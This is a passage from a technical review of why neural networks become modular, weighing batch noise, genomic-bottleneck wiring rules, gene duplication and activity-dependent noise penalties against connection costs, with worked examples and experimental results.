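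Noise can also draw a unit towards this state, because the noise weakens as the weights approach zero. The effect resembles multiplicative mutation, in which a weight might be equally likely to be multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6 at each step. The weight's average then grows by 5 per cent per step. But one step of each kind multiplies the weight by 0.9, so 50 of each leave it at less than 1 per cent of its original size. A few very large outcomes keep the average rising while most outcomes shrink towards zero. Noise can therefore eliminate a unit even when the average gradient would make it grow.

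The same process can make two units in a layer identical. Once they have the same incoming and outgoing weights, they receive the same gradients and stay identical. Chen and colleagues trained two image-recognition networks and found large clusters of units with nearly identical weights. Higher learning rates usually left fewer distinct units. The simple theory predicts that smaller batches will also leave fewer, but changing the batch size had more complicated effects.

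These simpler networks were often better at classifying new images. When the researchers kept the learning rate high even after accuracy had levelled off, the networks had fewer distinct units and were more accurate once the rate was lowered. In a linear model, noise also stopped the network from learning weak patterns, which were more likely to be accidents of the training data.

This noise does not create modules, because it removes or duplicates whole units, while modularity requires removing particular connections between groups. A unit that mixes information from the left and right pixels can survive with all its connections intact. If the noise removes an equal share of units from every part of a tangled network, the network becomes smaller but stays tangled.

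Newer work also measures simplicity rather than modularity. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, studied Muon, an optimiser that removes most of the information about a gradient's size from its updates. In their simple models, Muon learned strong and weak patterns at the same time when trained with full batches, but learned the strong ones first with small batches. Small batches also gave trained networks a lower effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions their weights use. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised total effective rank by about 0.6 per cent, or 0.3 per cent if the learning rate rose with it.

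Low rank is different from modularity and can conflict with it. A layer that connects each of ten inputs to its own output is perfectly modular, but its rank is ten, the highest possible. A layer that connects every input to every output with the same weight has rank one and no modules.

Batch noise may not always change the result much. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that linear networks learned strong patterns before weak ones with or without noise, although noise slowed learning. They also cite experiments by Vyas and colleagues in which networks that switched from high to low noise reached the same solution as networks trained with low noise throughout.

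### Batch noise when a modular solution is available

*Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing modularity, although it does not present its experiment that way. The experiment trained a two-layer linear network to reproduce its inputs at its outputs. This is the simplest modular goal in Friedlander and colleagues' model, since each output depends on only one input. The network can keep the signals separate, or mix them in the first layer and separate them in the second.

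The researchers added random noise to the target outputs, so the gradients kept varying even after the network had found a perfect solution. They describe the effect of this noise as an extra penalty on the average squared size of the batch gradient. If all outputs have equally noisy targets, the penalty on a perfect solution is

$$\frac{\eta d}{B} \sum w^2$$

where η is the learning rate, d is the number of signals, B is the batch size and the sum runs over all weights in the two layers. This is the same sum of squares that determined sensitivity in the two-signal example. It is smallest when the first layer is a rotation or reflection of the signals and the second layer reverses it. Keeping every signal separate is one such solution, but the penalty is the same for infinitely many others that mix the signals.

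The trained networks behaved as predicted. In 16 runs with 16 signals, the layers ended up close to rotations or reflections, but generally not close to the solution that kept every signal separate. Noise had balanced the sizes of the weights without separating the signals. When some targets were noisier than others, the first layer stretched the corresponding signals more, but according to the theory, the hidden units could still mix them.

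Two changes did bring the network close to the modular solution. One was adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, when all targets were equally noisy. The other was writing each layer's weights as the product of two tables. The noise in each table then depended on the size of the other table's entries, so it shrank as both tables approached zero, and the weights collapsed as they did in Chen and colleagues' networks.

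However, this network had skip connections, which carry each signal past a layer unchanged. The trained weights only added changes to these separate paths, so shrinking the weights to zero left the paths that the researchers had built in. Without skip connections, weight decay would penalise the separate and rotated solutions equally, because their squared weights have the same sum.

Batch noise doesn't always lead to flat regions either. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, solved a model in which gradient descent with random batches has no built-in bias towards flatness. According to Arditi and colleagues, training in this model tends towards the flattest solution when all targets are equally noisy, but it can tend towards a sharper one when some targets are noisier than others.

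There is therefore good evidence that search noise can make trained networks simpler, but no evidence that it makes them modular. None of these studies of batch noise measured whether the connections formed modules. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* reports more modular wiring as noise increases, but that noise is in the units rather than in the search. A direct test would vary only the batch noise on a task with separable parts, such as the retina task, and compare networks with the same accuracy and number of connections.

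## Building a network from a compact genome

The remaining explanation is that modules come from the compact rules that a small genome needs to build a large brain.

### How much a genome can hold

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, introduced the term "genomic bottleneck" and estimated how far the genome falls short of a full list of connections. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. Each is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the whole genome holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. To list a connection, the genome would have to pick out its target among all the neurons, which takes

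$$\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37 \text{ bits}$$

The full list therefore takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome could hold even if every letter helped to wire the brain. Recording the strengths of the connections would take still more bits.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, give a rougher estimate for the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They put the genome at about 10⁹ bits and the list of connections at 10¹⁵ or more. The second figure already assumes sparse wiring, so sparseness alone can't make the list fit in the genome.

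The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, but even a human genome 40 times as large would be about 15,000 times too small to specify every connection in the brain. Zador suggests that a small genome may be an advantage.

The count applies only to a list that specifies every connection. A brain doesn't need such a list if many wirings work equally well or if experience fills in the details. Young rats, for example, form a map of space in the hippocampus the first time they explore an open area, but the map's contents depend on where they are. The arithmetic is therefore good evidence that the genome holds rules, but it doesn't show whether those rules produce modules.

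### From genes to wiring

An animal begins as a single cell. Some of its genes produce proteins that bind to DNA and raise or lower the activity of other genes. As cells divide and exchange signals, they settle into different stable patterns of gene activity and so become different types of cell. Mitchell and Cheney (2024) point out in *The Genomic Code* that the genome only has to steer processes that would happen anyway, so it doesn't need to encode the physics involved, such as how proteins fold or how cells stick together.

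A neuron's active genes determine which proteins it carries on its surface. Growing nerve fibres use these proteins as markers to find their targets. Some markers form gradients, becoming steadily more common from one side of a region to the other. These gradients guide fibres from the retina to the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain, so that neighbouring points in the eye connect to neighbouring points there. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (Barabási, Beynon and colleagues, 2023) describes how spontaneous activity and competition between fibres then refine the map before the eyes open.

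When a fibre reaches another cell, the markers on the two cells influence whether they connect. These rules are short because they apply to types of cell rather than to individual cells. With 1,000 types there are a million ordered pairs, so a table with eight bits per pair takes 8 million bits, well under 1 per cent of the human genome. The same table works whether the brain has ten thousand neurons or ten billion.

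Development can also repeat a whole group of cells along with its connections. Many brain regions consist of similar columns of cells, and Shuvaev and colleagues note that this repetition reduces the information needed to wire them. The fly's visual system has repeated units called cartridges. According to *A common evolutionary origin for the ON- and OFF-edge motion detection pathways*, each cartridge in one layer of this system has the same five cells in every species examined. Researchers have long speculated that the mammalian cortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit. In support of this idea, Zador notes that the visual and auditory areas have similar wiring, although each has its own peculiarities.

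### Copying a part that works

Evolution can also add copies of a part. In gene duplication, a copying error leaves the genome with two copies of a gene, and one can keep doing the original job while the other changes. *Evolution of neural circuitry and cognition* applies the same reasoning to circuits. If a mutation makes development build a circuit twice, the original still works, so the copy can change more freely.

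This should favour modules, because a self-contained part is easier to copy. A second copy of the left detector in the retina network would work once it had inputs and somewhere to send its output. Copying a group of units from a tangled network would also copy their links to the rest of the network, which could disturb the units they connect to.

The cerebellum, for example, which helps control movement, contains clusters of neurons called cerebellar nuclei. *Conference Report*, an account of a meeting on cerebellar development, lists three pairs of nuclei for mammals, two for reptiles and birds, and one for amphibians and cartilaginous fishes such as sharks. No one has reported any in jawless vertebrates. Justus Kebschull and colleagues studied gene activity in these cells and proposed that new nuclei arise when an ancestral nucleus is duplicated with its whole set of cell types and the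 copy then changes.

*Whole-body connectome of a segmented annelid larva* describes a worm in which duplication may have produced parallel pathways. Several similar types of sensory neuron each connect to their own subset of partner neurons, and the partners also resemble one another. *A modular circuit architecture coordinates the diversification of courtship strategies in Drosophila* suggests that separate circuits of this kind, possibly produced by duplication, make it easier for complex behaviour to diversify.

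However, the copies may not end up separate. *Brain evolution by brain pathway duplication* reports that in parrots, researchers have so far found duplicates only of the song regions in the cortex, so both copies may connect to the same regions deeper in the brain. In Tosh's simulations, copying also reduced performance at first. Small networks recovered quickly, but larger ones took longer. Whether a copy lasts until performance recovers depends on chance and on how strict selection is.

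The evidence from networks of interacting proteins is mixed. *In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks* found that real networks were more modular than randomly rewired ones but that their modules had little biological significance. The modules may therefore be a by-product of gene duplication. But Emmert-Streib (2012), in *Limitations of Gene Duplication Models*, found that well-known models of duplication do not reproduce crucial features of the modules in real protein networks.

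### Why short descriptions might favour modules

The main argument from the genomic bottleneck is that reusable parts take little information to describe. A circuit of 100 neurons has 10,000 possible connections, so listing which ones exist takes 10,000 bits. Describing a million copies of this circuit takes the same 10,000 bits, plus a rule for placing and joining them. Describing a million different circuits of the same size would take 10¹⁰ bits, more than the human genome holds.

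*Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) therefore predicts that brains built under this constraint will have efficient, reusable modules rather than circuits hard-coded for particular tasks. Shuvaev and colleagues similarly suggest that the bottleneck has led evolution to find the most useful circuit patterns. This is a strong argument for repeated parts, though the copies could still connect densely to one another.

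Mitchell and Cheney compare the genome to the middle of an autoencoder, a network that squeezes data through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. The narrow layer can't store every detail, so the network tends to encode what the examples have in common. In their analogy, evolution compresses information about the organism into the genome, and development turns it back into a body, with some random variation each time. They prefer this to a blueprint analogy because parts of the genome don't correspond to parts of the body.

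Mitchell and Cheney use "emergent modularity" to mean that selection can change traits separately. Breeders, for example, can change one trait without shifting the average of the others, even though most genetic variants affect several traits. This is different from modular wiring, since an animal's size and coat colour could vary independently even if its brain had no modules. Mitchell and Cheney attribute modularity to connection costs and to environments in which different factors vary independently. These are the wiring and task explanations, so their account gives little separate support to the genome explanation.

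### Mutations that favour simple forms

In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) argue that random mutations favour forms with short descriptions even if the size of the genome is not a limit. Suppose a genome has 100 letters, each 0 or 1. If a form depends on only 20 of them, the other 80 can take any value, so 2⁸⁰ genomes produce it. If a form depends on 40 letters, only 2⁶⁰ genomes do. Random mutations are therefore about a million times as likely to produce the simpler form.

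Johnston and colleagues use a general version of this argument. For many sets of developmental rules, the probability that a random genome produces a form p has an upper limit:

$$P(p) \le 2^{-aK(p)-b}$$

K(p) is approximately the length of the shortest description of p, and a and b depend on the rules. If a is 1, every extra bit of description halves the limit.

One test of the idea used a model of proteins that join into larger complexes. Each genome described up to 16 types of square tile and which of their edges stick together. The program gave all shapes made of 16 tiles the same, maximum fitness. Only 17 of the 13,079,255 possible 16-tile shapes look the same after a quarter turn. These 17 made up about 30 per cent of the shapes on which evolution settled, more than 200,000 times their share of the possibilities. In a database of more than 34,000 real protein complexes, symmetric forms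 were also far more common than expected. Naturally occurring RNA molecules tended to fold into simple shapes too.

This is strong evidence that evolution can produce repeated parts without selecting for them. The link to modularity is more speculative. Johnston and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that simple parts tolerate more mutations, so they can gain new functions without losing their old ones, and that this may make modular systems easier to evolve.

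*Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* found the same preference for simplicity in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, computer-drawn creatures based on a simplified model of development, but notes that clear evidence from real development will be harder to obtain. Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil (2018) report in *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* that simulated evolution can produce modularity when mutations favour simplicity. They built this preference into the mutations, whereas in Johnston and colleagues' model it came from the way genomes produce shapes.

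### A small network that writes a larger one

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a compact description can hold enough information for a network to work without training. They used a large network to perform the task and a much smaller genomic network to generate the large network's weights. As in HyperNEAT, the small network returns the weight between any two neurons, but here it identifies them by labels.

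For the simplest task, each label had ten binary digits, which can represent the presence or absence of ten surface markers. Nearby pixels had similar labels. In an earlier version of the study, *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Koulakov, Shuvaev and colleagues (2022) explain that a digit could also indicate cell type, such as whether a neuron excites or inhibits others.

Labels stay short even for very large networks, because each of N neurons needs only log₂N binary digits. Thirty-four digits are enough for the 10¹⁰ neurons of the human cortex. A small genomic network can therefore specify the wiring of a huge brain, but only if the connections follow a fairly simple rule based on the labels.

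The researchers looked for a genomic network that minimised

$$J = E_0 + \gamma H$$

where E₀ is the large network's error before any training, H is the amount of information in the genomic network, and γ sets the balance between them. In practice, they chose a size for the genomic network and then reduced the error. They trained the large network for a while, trained the genomic network to reproduce its weights, and used the result to rebuild the large network. They repeated this 500 times. Animals can't write what they learn back into their genomes like this, but Shuvaev and colleagues argue that the net effect resembles that of natural selection.

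They first used images of handwritten digits and then colour photographs from ten categories, such as aeroplanes and cats. Random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time on either task.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of an uncompressed, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
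| Photographs | 146-fold | 72% | 89% |
| Photographs | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

The large network for digits had 636,010 adjustable values. The genomic networks that generated its layers had 1,973 values in total at 322-fold compression and 613 at 1,038-fold compression. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the generated weights, so the genomic networks had encoded where the weights belonged as well as their typical sizes.

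A network that started with the digit network's compressed weights learned to classify images of clothing slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest this is because digits are too simple to require features useful for other images.

Transfer worked better from photographs to images of house numbers. A network with random weights needed about 20 passes through the training data to learn the new task. Starting with all nine layers of the trained photograph network cut this to about one pass, and the compressed version did just as well with 92 times fewer values. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50 per cent accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 without compression. Compression also helped when they transferred the first two layers. Transferring only the last two compressed layers made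 learning slower than starting from random weights, probably because these layers were specific to the photographs.

The method also worked for networks that learn from rewards. In the video game BeamRider, a network compressed about 3,500-fold played almost as well from the start as a fully trained one. In another task, a network had to make a simulated cheetah run as fast as possible. Uncompressed networks often learned to make it tumble or slide on its back, but with 4.9-fold compression it ran normally from the start. When the researchers increased gravity by half, the compressed network did poorly at first but improved faster than the uncompressed one.

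These experiments are good evidence that a short description can produce a working network, and that compression can sometimes preserve its most general features. They are much weaker evidence about modularity, because the article reports no modularity score and doesn't test whether different groups of units serve different sub-tasks. Shuvaev and colleagues did find that the compressed digit network's weights could be described with fewer dimensions, but, like low rank, this doesn't imply modules. Each layer also had its own genomic network, so the method couldn't reuse one rule in several layers.

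Even the 3,500-fold compression is far below the 600,000-fold gap for the human brain. The method is also more exact than biological development, because the same genomic network always produces the same weights. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a variant in which the genome encodes only how likely different weights are.

### Wiring rules as a starting point for learning

Barabási and colleagues used a model closer to the biology of surface markers. Each neuron expresses a set of genes at different levels, and the weight from neuron i to neuron j is

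$$w_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} x_{ia}\, o_{ab}\, x_{jb}$$

Here x_ia is the level of gene a in neuron i, x_jb is the level of gene b in neuron j, and o_ab is how strongly the two genes' products interact. If these are 2, 0.5 and 3, this pair of genes adds 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3 to the weight. Training adjusts the gene levels and interaction strengths, and the program then recalculates all the weights.

On its own, this rule reduced the number of adjustable values only slightly. A single-layer network with 7,840 weights reached 93 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits when trained directly. The gene-based version needed nine genes to match that accuracy, which required about 90 per cent as many adjustable values.

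Barabási and colleagues made the description much shorter by placing the neurons on a grid and letting the level of each gene fall off with distance from a centre. Each gene then needed only three values per layer, two for the position of its centre and one for its spread, however many neurons there were. The single-layer network exceeded 80 per cent accuracy with less than 2 per cent of the original number of values. A network with two layers of weights exceeded the same accuracy with about 0.025 per cent, a compression of roughly 4,000-fold.

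However, a non-biological method that builds the weights by combining a limited number of random patterns did about as well on the two-layer network. The high compression may therefore be due more to the simplicity of the task than to the advantages of gene-based rules. On the single-layer network, the spatial rules did better than random patterns when there were few values to adjust.

Barabási and colleagues also tested whether wiring rules can prepare a network to learn. The network saw one example of each of five unfamiliar written characters and then had to recognise new examples. The gene-based network without spatial rules reached 90.5 per cent accuracy with a tenth of the usual number of values, compared with 89.5 per cent for a directly encoded network. Prolonged training made the directly encoded network worse, but not the gene-based one. The spatial version still reached 83.2 per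 cent with a thousandfold compression.

Unlike Shuvaev and colleagues, they tracked modularity during training on the digits. In the version without spatial rules, modularity rose early, levelled off and then fell, as earlier studies had found in ordinary networks. In the spatial version, which allowed far more compression, it did not change significantly, even though training improved the compact rules and made the network better at its task. The spatial rules might still have made the wiring modular from the start.

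### Compact links between copied modules

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) combined a genomic network with duplication. The researchers trained a module of 20 to 80 neurons on an easy memory task, such as telling whether the last two digits in a sequence contained an odd number of ones. They then added a copy of the module for the last three digits, another for the last four, and so on. The connections inside each copy stayed the same, and training adjusted the links from one module to the next. Because the researchers built in the modules, the experiment tests only how compactly a genome can describe the links between them.

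The team had earlier found that copying these links along with the modules didn't work. Training the links directly worked, but with 80 neurons per module, each new module added 6,400 weights. A small genomic network could generate all the links instead, and its size stayed nearly constant as the task became harder.

The compact genome also generated links that were more similar from module to module than those from direct training, even though exact copies had failed. The average correlation between the weights leading into different modules was 0.67 to 0.90, depending on module size, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 under direct training. The team needed two to six basic patterns to reconstruct the links for the first 30 modules with 90 per cent fidelity in the genomic version, and more than 20 in the directly trained one.

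The generated links also seemed more robust. When Hamidi and colleagues added random changes to the weights of networks with small modules, those with generated links remained more accurate. But the changes were the same absolute size in both kinds of network, although the original weights differed in scale. The same change does less harm to large weights than to small ones, so this may explain some of the difference.

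## Is noise a separate cause, or a connection cost in another form?

McCourt and colleagues argue that noise produces modules because errors travel along connections, so every unnecessary connection makes a wrong answer more likely. A connection cost also penalizes unnecessary connections. Noise might therefore be a connection cost in another form, with the penalty coming from unreliability instead of the use of material and energy. If so, any penalty that removes enough connections should produce the same modules as noise does.

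Daoyuan Qian, Qiyao Liang and Ila Fiete made the most direct comparison so far in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025). Fiete had also worked on the Boolean networks. In this study, the researchers trained ordinary networks by gradient descent, worked out which penalty the noise amounts to, and compared that penalty with standard ones.

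### Noise that grows with activity

Their network had four inputs, three hidden layers of 32 units and four outputs, with every unit connected to all units in the next layer. Each output had to compute a different nonlinear function of a single input:

$$y_i = f_i(x_i)$$

The researchers generated the four functions at random and drew each input independently from the range −2 to 2. A network can solve this task either by using four separate paths or by mixing the inputs in its early layers and separating them again later.

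During training, the program added a random error to the activity h of each hidden unit. The error had an average of zero and a variance of

$$\sigma^2 |h|^{\alpha}$$

The exponent α sets how fast the noise grows with activity. If α is 0, the noise is additive and has the same size for every unit. If α is 1, the variance is proportional to activity. This is called Poisson noise and resembles the noise in some real neurons. If α is 2, the noise is multiplicative, so the typical error itself is proportional to activity. The researchers set σ to 0.1, so a unit with an activity of 4 had a typical error of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 in the three cases.

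To measure modularity, they grouped the units in each layer by how similar their incoming connections were, rather than using Q. They found the groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from these similarities. The number of zero eigenvalues is the number of groups that share no inputs, so a network with four separate paths should have four eigenvalues near zero and a large gap before the fifth.

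On the same task, networks trained with Poisson or multiplicative noise showed this gap, but networks trained with additive noise or no noise did not. Noise therefore produced the gap in these networks only when it grew with activity.

### The penalty that noise adds

The reason is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer. Let w_kj be the weight from hidden unit j to output k, and let η_j be the random error in unit j. The noise shifts output k by the sum of w_kj η_j over all hidden units. Because the errors are independent and average zero, the products of different errors cancel out on average and only the squares remain. Summed over the outputs, the average squared error therefore rises by

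$$\sigma^2 \sum_{j,k} w_{kj}^2\, |h_j|^{\alpha}$$

So training with noise has the same average effect as adding this term to the loss. The term is a kind of connection cost, but the penalty on each connection depends on how active the sending unit is.

If α is 0, the activity drops out and leaves only the sum of squared weights, which is known as weight decay or an L2 penalty. As in the earlier example of a linear network that carries two signals to two outputs, mixing the channels leaves this sum unchanged, so additive noise does not favor keeping them separate.

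The same example shows how Poisson noise differs. The separate design has four connections of strength 1, and the mixed design has eight of strength 0.71, which rotate the signals by 45 degrees. Suppose only one input is on at a time, with a strength of 1.

With Poisson noise, each input in the separate design activates one hidden unit, which has an activity of 1 and one outgoing connection of strength 1, so the penalty per input is 1. In the mixed design, both hidden units have an activity of size 0.71. The squares of each unit's outgoing weights add up to 1, so the penalty per input is the sum of the two activity sizes, or 1.41. The table gives totals for the two inputs, leaving out σ², and also lists the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the sizes of all weights.

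| Design | Poisson noise | Multiplicative noise | Weight decay | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate channels | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Channels mixed at 45 degrees | 2.83 | 2 | 4 | 5.66 |

Poisson noise favours the separate design here, but only because one input is on at a time. If both inputs are on together, the mixed design's two hidden units have activities of 1.41 and 0, so its penalty is 1.41, compared with 2 for the separate design. In a linear network, therefore, which design Poisson noise favours depends on the data.

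Qian, Liang and Fiete confirmed the prediction for the case where only one input is on at a time. They trained a linear network with 32 hidden units to copy four such inputs. Under Poisson noise, the hidden units divided into four groups, one for each input. They also derived a penalty, L12, for this case, which multiplies each unit's squared outgoing weights by the total size of its incoming weights. This penalty produced the same groups even when all the inputs were on together.

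### Why the shape of a unit's response matters

Both designs in the table score the same under multiplicative noise, because the score then depends on the sum of the squared activities, which rotation doesn't change. As this suggests, a linear network trained to copy four inputs under multiplicative noise ended up densely connected and without modules. The nonlinear networks, however, became modular under the same noise.

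Their units were leaky ReLUs, which pass positive totals on unchanged and multiply negative ones by 0.1. Such a unit distorts a signal between −2 and 2 unless a constant offset of 2 keeps it positive. A mixture of two such signals, each at a strength of 0.71, ranges from −2.83 to 2.83 and needs an offset of 2.83. Mixing therefore raises the average squared activity from 5.33 to 9.33, which increases the noise penalty by 75 per cent. A linear unit needs no offset, so mixing doesn't increase its noise penalty.

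This is probably only part of the explanation, because a network with spare units can avoid the offset by using one unit for the positive half of a signal and another for the negative half. Qian, Liang and Fiete describe the unit's response more generally as a switch that determines how strongly the penalty acts on the weights. They predicted that the penalty would have less effect on units whose output levels off for large inputs. Networks built from two standard types of such units, tanh and sigmoid, were less modular. Tanh networks were slightly less modular than sigmoid networks, perhaps because tanh units are almost linear for small inputs.

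In Ikemoto and Sekiyama's model, by contrast, modules evolved in networks of saturating units, so the kind of unit that favours modules seems to depend on the noise and the task.

### Comparing the penalties

In a network with several hidden layers, noise from each layer passes through all the later ones, so the exact penalty is complicated. Qian, Liang and Fiete used a simpler version, called weighted activity, which adds up the squared weight times activity for each pair of neighbouring layers. They set α = 2 in most of their tests. They also trained the same kind of network on the four functions with different penalties and no noise, and with dropout, a standard technique that switches off randomly chosen units during training.

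| Added to training | What it penalises | Resulting wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted activity | squared weight × squared activity | four modules |
| Activity alone | squared activity | modular, but with dead units |
| L2 (weight decay) | squared weight | no modules |
| L1 | size of weight | very sparse, no stable modules |
| L12 | squared outgoing weights × size of incoming weights | modular, with some dead units |
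| Dropout | random loss of 5 per cent of units | modular |

A dead unit has stopped contributing to the network. Penalising activity alone produces dead units because it reduces the activity of every active unit, including those whose output hardly affects the next layer. Penalising weighted activity suppresses a unit less when its outgoing connections are weak, so the unit can remain active and become useful later.

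Dropout works because it is also a form of noise that grows with activity. If a unit has activity h and the program switches it off with probability p, the error is −h with probability p and zero otherwise. The average squared error is

$$p\,h^2$$

which has the same form as multiplicative noise. With p = 0.05 it is 0.05h², five times the variance of the multiplicative noise in the main experiment.

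The result for weighted activity separates two effects that were combined in the Boolean networks, whose noisy runs had both operating noise and noisy fitness scores. Noise in the units also adds noise to the search, because it makes the gradients noisy. The penalty on weighted activity is fixed and adds no randomness, yet it still produced modules. In the gradient-trained networks, then, the modules come from the harm done by unreliable signals and don't require search noise.

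Reducing neural activity alone also produced modules. This makes it harder to single out noise as the cause, because an animal that needed to save energy would also benefit from less active neurons.

### Where noise and a connection cost disagree

Poisson noise and L1 both favour the separate design in the two-input example, but they favour different numbers of units per channel. Suppose a signal of strength 1 can travel through one linear unit with connections of strength 1, or through four with connections of strength ½. Each of the four contributes ½ × ½ = ¼ of the output, so both versions copy the signal correctly.

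The L1 penalty is 2 for the single unit and 8 × ½ = 4 for the four units. Under multiplicative noise, the penalty is 1 for the single unit and 4 × ¼ × ¼ = ¼ for the four, because independent errors partly cancel. The L1 penalty is therefore lowest when the path is one unit wide, while the noise penalty falls as the signal is spread over more units. In the linear network trained with Poisson noise, all the units within each group were in fact active and densely connected.

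A network can also reduce some noise penalties by using stronger signals. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the output of a linear or ReLU network unchanged, but halves the Poisson noise penalty. It doesn't change the multiplicative noise penalty, and it can increase the L1 penalty. For a unit with one incoming and one outgoing weight, both of strength 1, the L1 penalty rises from 2 to 2.5. If networks can become more active, Poisson noise may therefore have little effect on their wiring, unless high activity is also penalized.

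Earlier experiments with dropout are consistent with noise favouring redundancy. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, trained 249 networks to recognise handwritten digits and grouped the hidden units by how similarly they behaved. Dropout raised modularity more than L1 or L2 did, although they had expected it to lower modularity by spreading each function over many units. The number of groups hardly changed, but the units within each group became near-copies of one another, which they point out has little to do with modules in the ordinary sense.

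In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) looked at the wiring instead. They trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, removed 90 per cent of the connections during further training and divided each network into 12 clusters. They then shuffled the weights within each layer to measure how well the same weights would cluster by chance. In networks trained on digits with dropout, about 70 per cent of the connection weight of a typical cluster led outside it, compared with 77 per cent after shuffling. With an L1 penalty, the figure was 84 per cent, compared with 23 per cent after shuffling.

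All five dropout networks were more clustered than all 50 of their shuffled versions, and none of the five L1 networks were. However, networks trained without any regulariser also passed this test, by a smaller margin. The clusters sent 70 per cent of their connection weight outside, so they were hardly modules, and dropout did not reliably help in small, differently designed image-recognition networks. These results suggest that dropout and L1 affect wiring differently, but they don't show that dropout usually creates separate modules. The evidence for that comes from the task with four functions, where the groups matched the four inputs.

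### How the network finds where to mix

Most real tasks require combining some information. Qian, Liang and Fiete therefore changed the task so that the network had to mix the second and third channels, again by a rotation of 45 degrees. In one version it had to mix the two inputs before applying the functions, and in the other it had to mix the functions' outputs.

Networks trained with weighted activity learned to mix channels at the right place in both versions. When the inputs had to mix first, the first layer of connections had three groups, one of which combined the two channels, and the later layers had four. When the results had to mix, the network kept four separate channels until its last layer of connections. The penalty therefore allowed connections between channels where the task required them, but confined them to as few layers as possible.

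The penalty on weighted activity also made the networks more robust to noise. When the researchers added multiplicative noise after training, these networks made smaller errors than those trained with weight decay, as long as they had seen enough examples. This advantage and the modules appeared at about the same amount of training data.

### The price in accuracy and data

Stronger noise makes modules clearer but learning harder. In a test with small networks, raising the multiplicative noise widened the gap that indicates four modules, but it also increased the error on new examples, even when the noise was switched off. A σ of 0.1 was close to the best compromise. Weighted activity avoids the part of this problem caused by training with random errors.

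It does not avoid the need for data. Networks formed modules only after seeing enough different examples, and the number required grew exponentially with the number of inputs. To learn that the first output ignores the second input, a network has to compare examples that are close together but differ in the second input. Suppose it has to divide the range of each input into five steps to make such comparisons. With four inputs there are 5⁴ = 625 boxes to fill, and with eight there are 5⁸, or about 390,000. Each box also needs several examples, in proportion to the number of inputs. If D is the number of inputs and m the number of steps per input, the total grows roughly as

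$$D\,m^D$$

A learner restricted in advance to solutions in which each output depends on one input could learn all the functions from about as many examples as it needs to learn one function. The noise penalty therefore helps a network find a modular solution when the data are enough to identify one, but it can't make up for missing data.

Modules are much more useful if they exist from the start. Qian, Liang and Fiete built a network with a separate module for each of two inputs and trained it on a bell-shaped function, using only examples in which both inputs had the same sign. It usually predicted the function just as well when the signs differed, while fully connected networks made much larger errors. In two or three runs out of 20, the modular network learned a different function that fitted the training examples equally well. They suggest that modules evolve slowly and that development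 then builds them into each animal. Their experiments are consistent with this idea but did not include evolution or development.

### Sparse wiring without modules

The most puzzling result in the comparison is that L1 made the wiring sparse but not modular, while a connection cost did produce modules in the simulated evolution of Clune and colleagues. This can't be because L1 penalizes mixed and separate designs equally, since in the two-input example its penalty is 4 for the separate design and 5.66 for the mixed one.

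The measurement may explain part of the failure. If L1 works perfectly on the linear copying task, each of the four inputs uses one hidden unit and the other 28 do nothing. The signals are separate, but there are no groups of densely connected units. The module-counting method also rescales each unit's incoming weights to the same total length, so a dead unit with tiny leftover weights counts as much as a working one. Qian, Liang and Fiete note that the extreme sparsity makes the eigenvalues unstable. Clune and colleagues excluded unconnected units from their results.

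The penalties also differ in how they treat connection strength. Clune and colleagues penalised the number or squared length of connections, whatever their strength. L1 gives two connections of strength ½ the same total penalty as one of strength 1, so a network can keep many weak connections for the same penalty as a few strong ones. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, used a logarithmic penalty that is closer to counting connections. It is 0.69 for one connection of strength 1 and 0.81 for two of strength ½. They trained networks to move an agent through small grids, and at the same rate of success this penalty produced more isolated modules than L1 did.

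Soligo and colleagues also tested removing the distances between units and the periodic swapping of their positions. Both features made modules more isolated, but they mattered less as the penalty grew stronger, probably because a very sparse network has to use separate paths anyway. Sparsity alone can therefore separate paths in trained networks, at least when the penalty is close to counting connections and dead units are removed. Penalising distance also made the modules in the wiring match more closely the groups of units that were active together.

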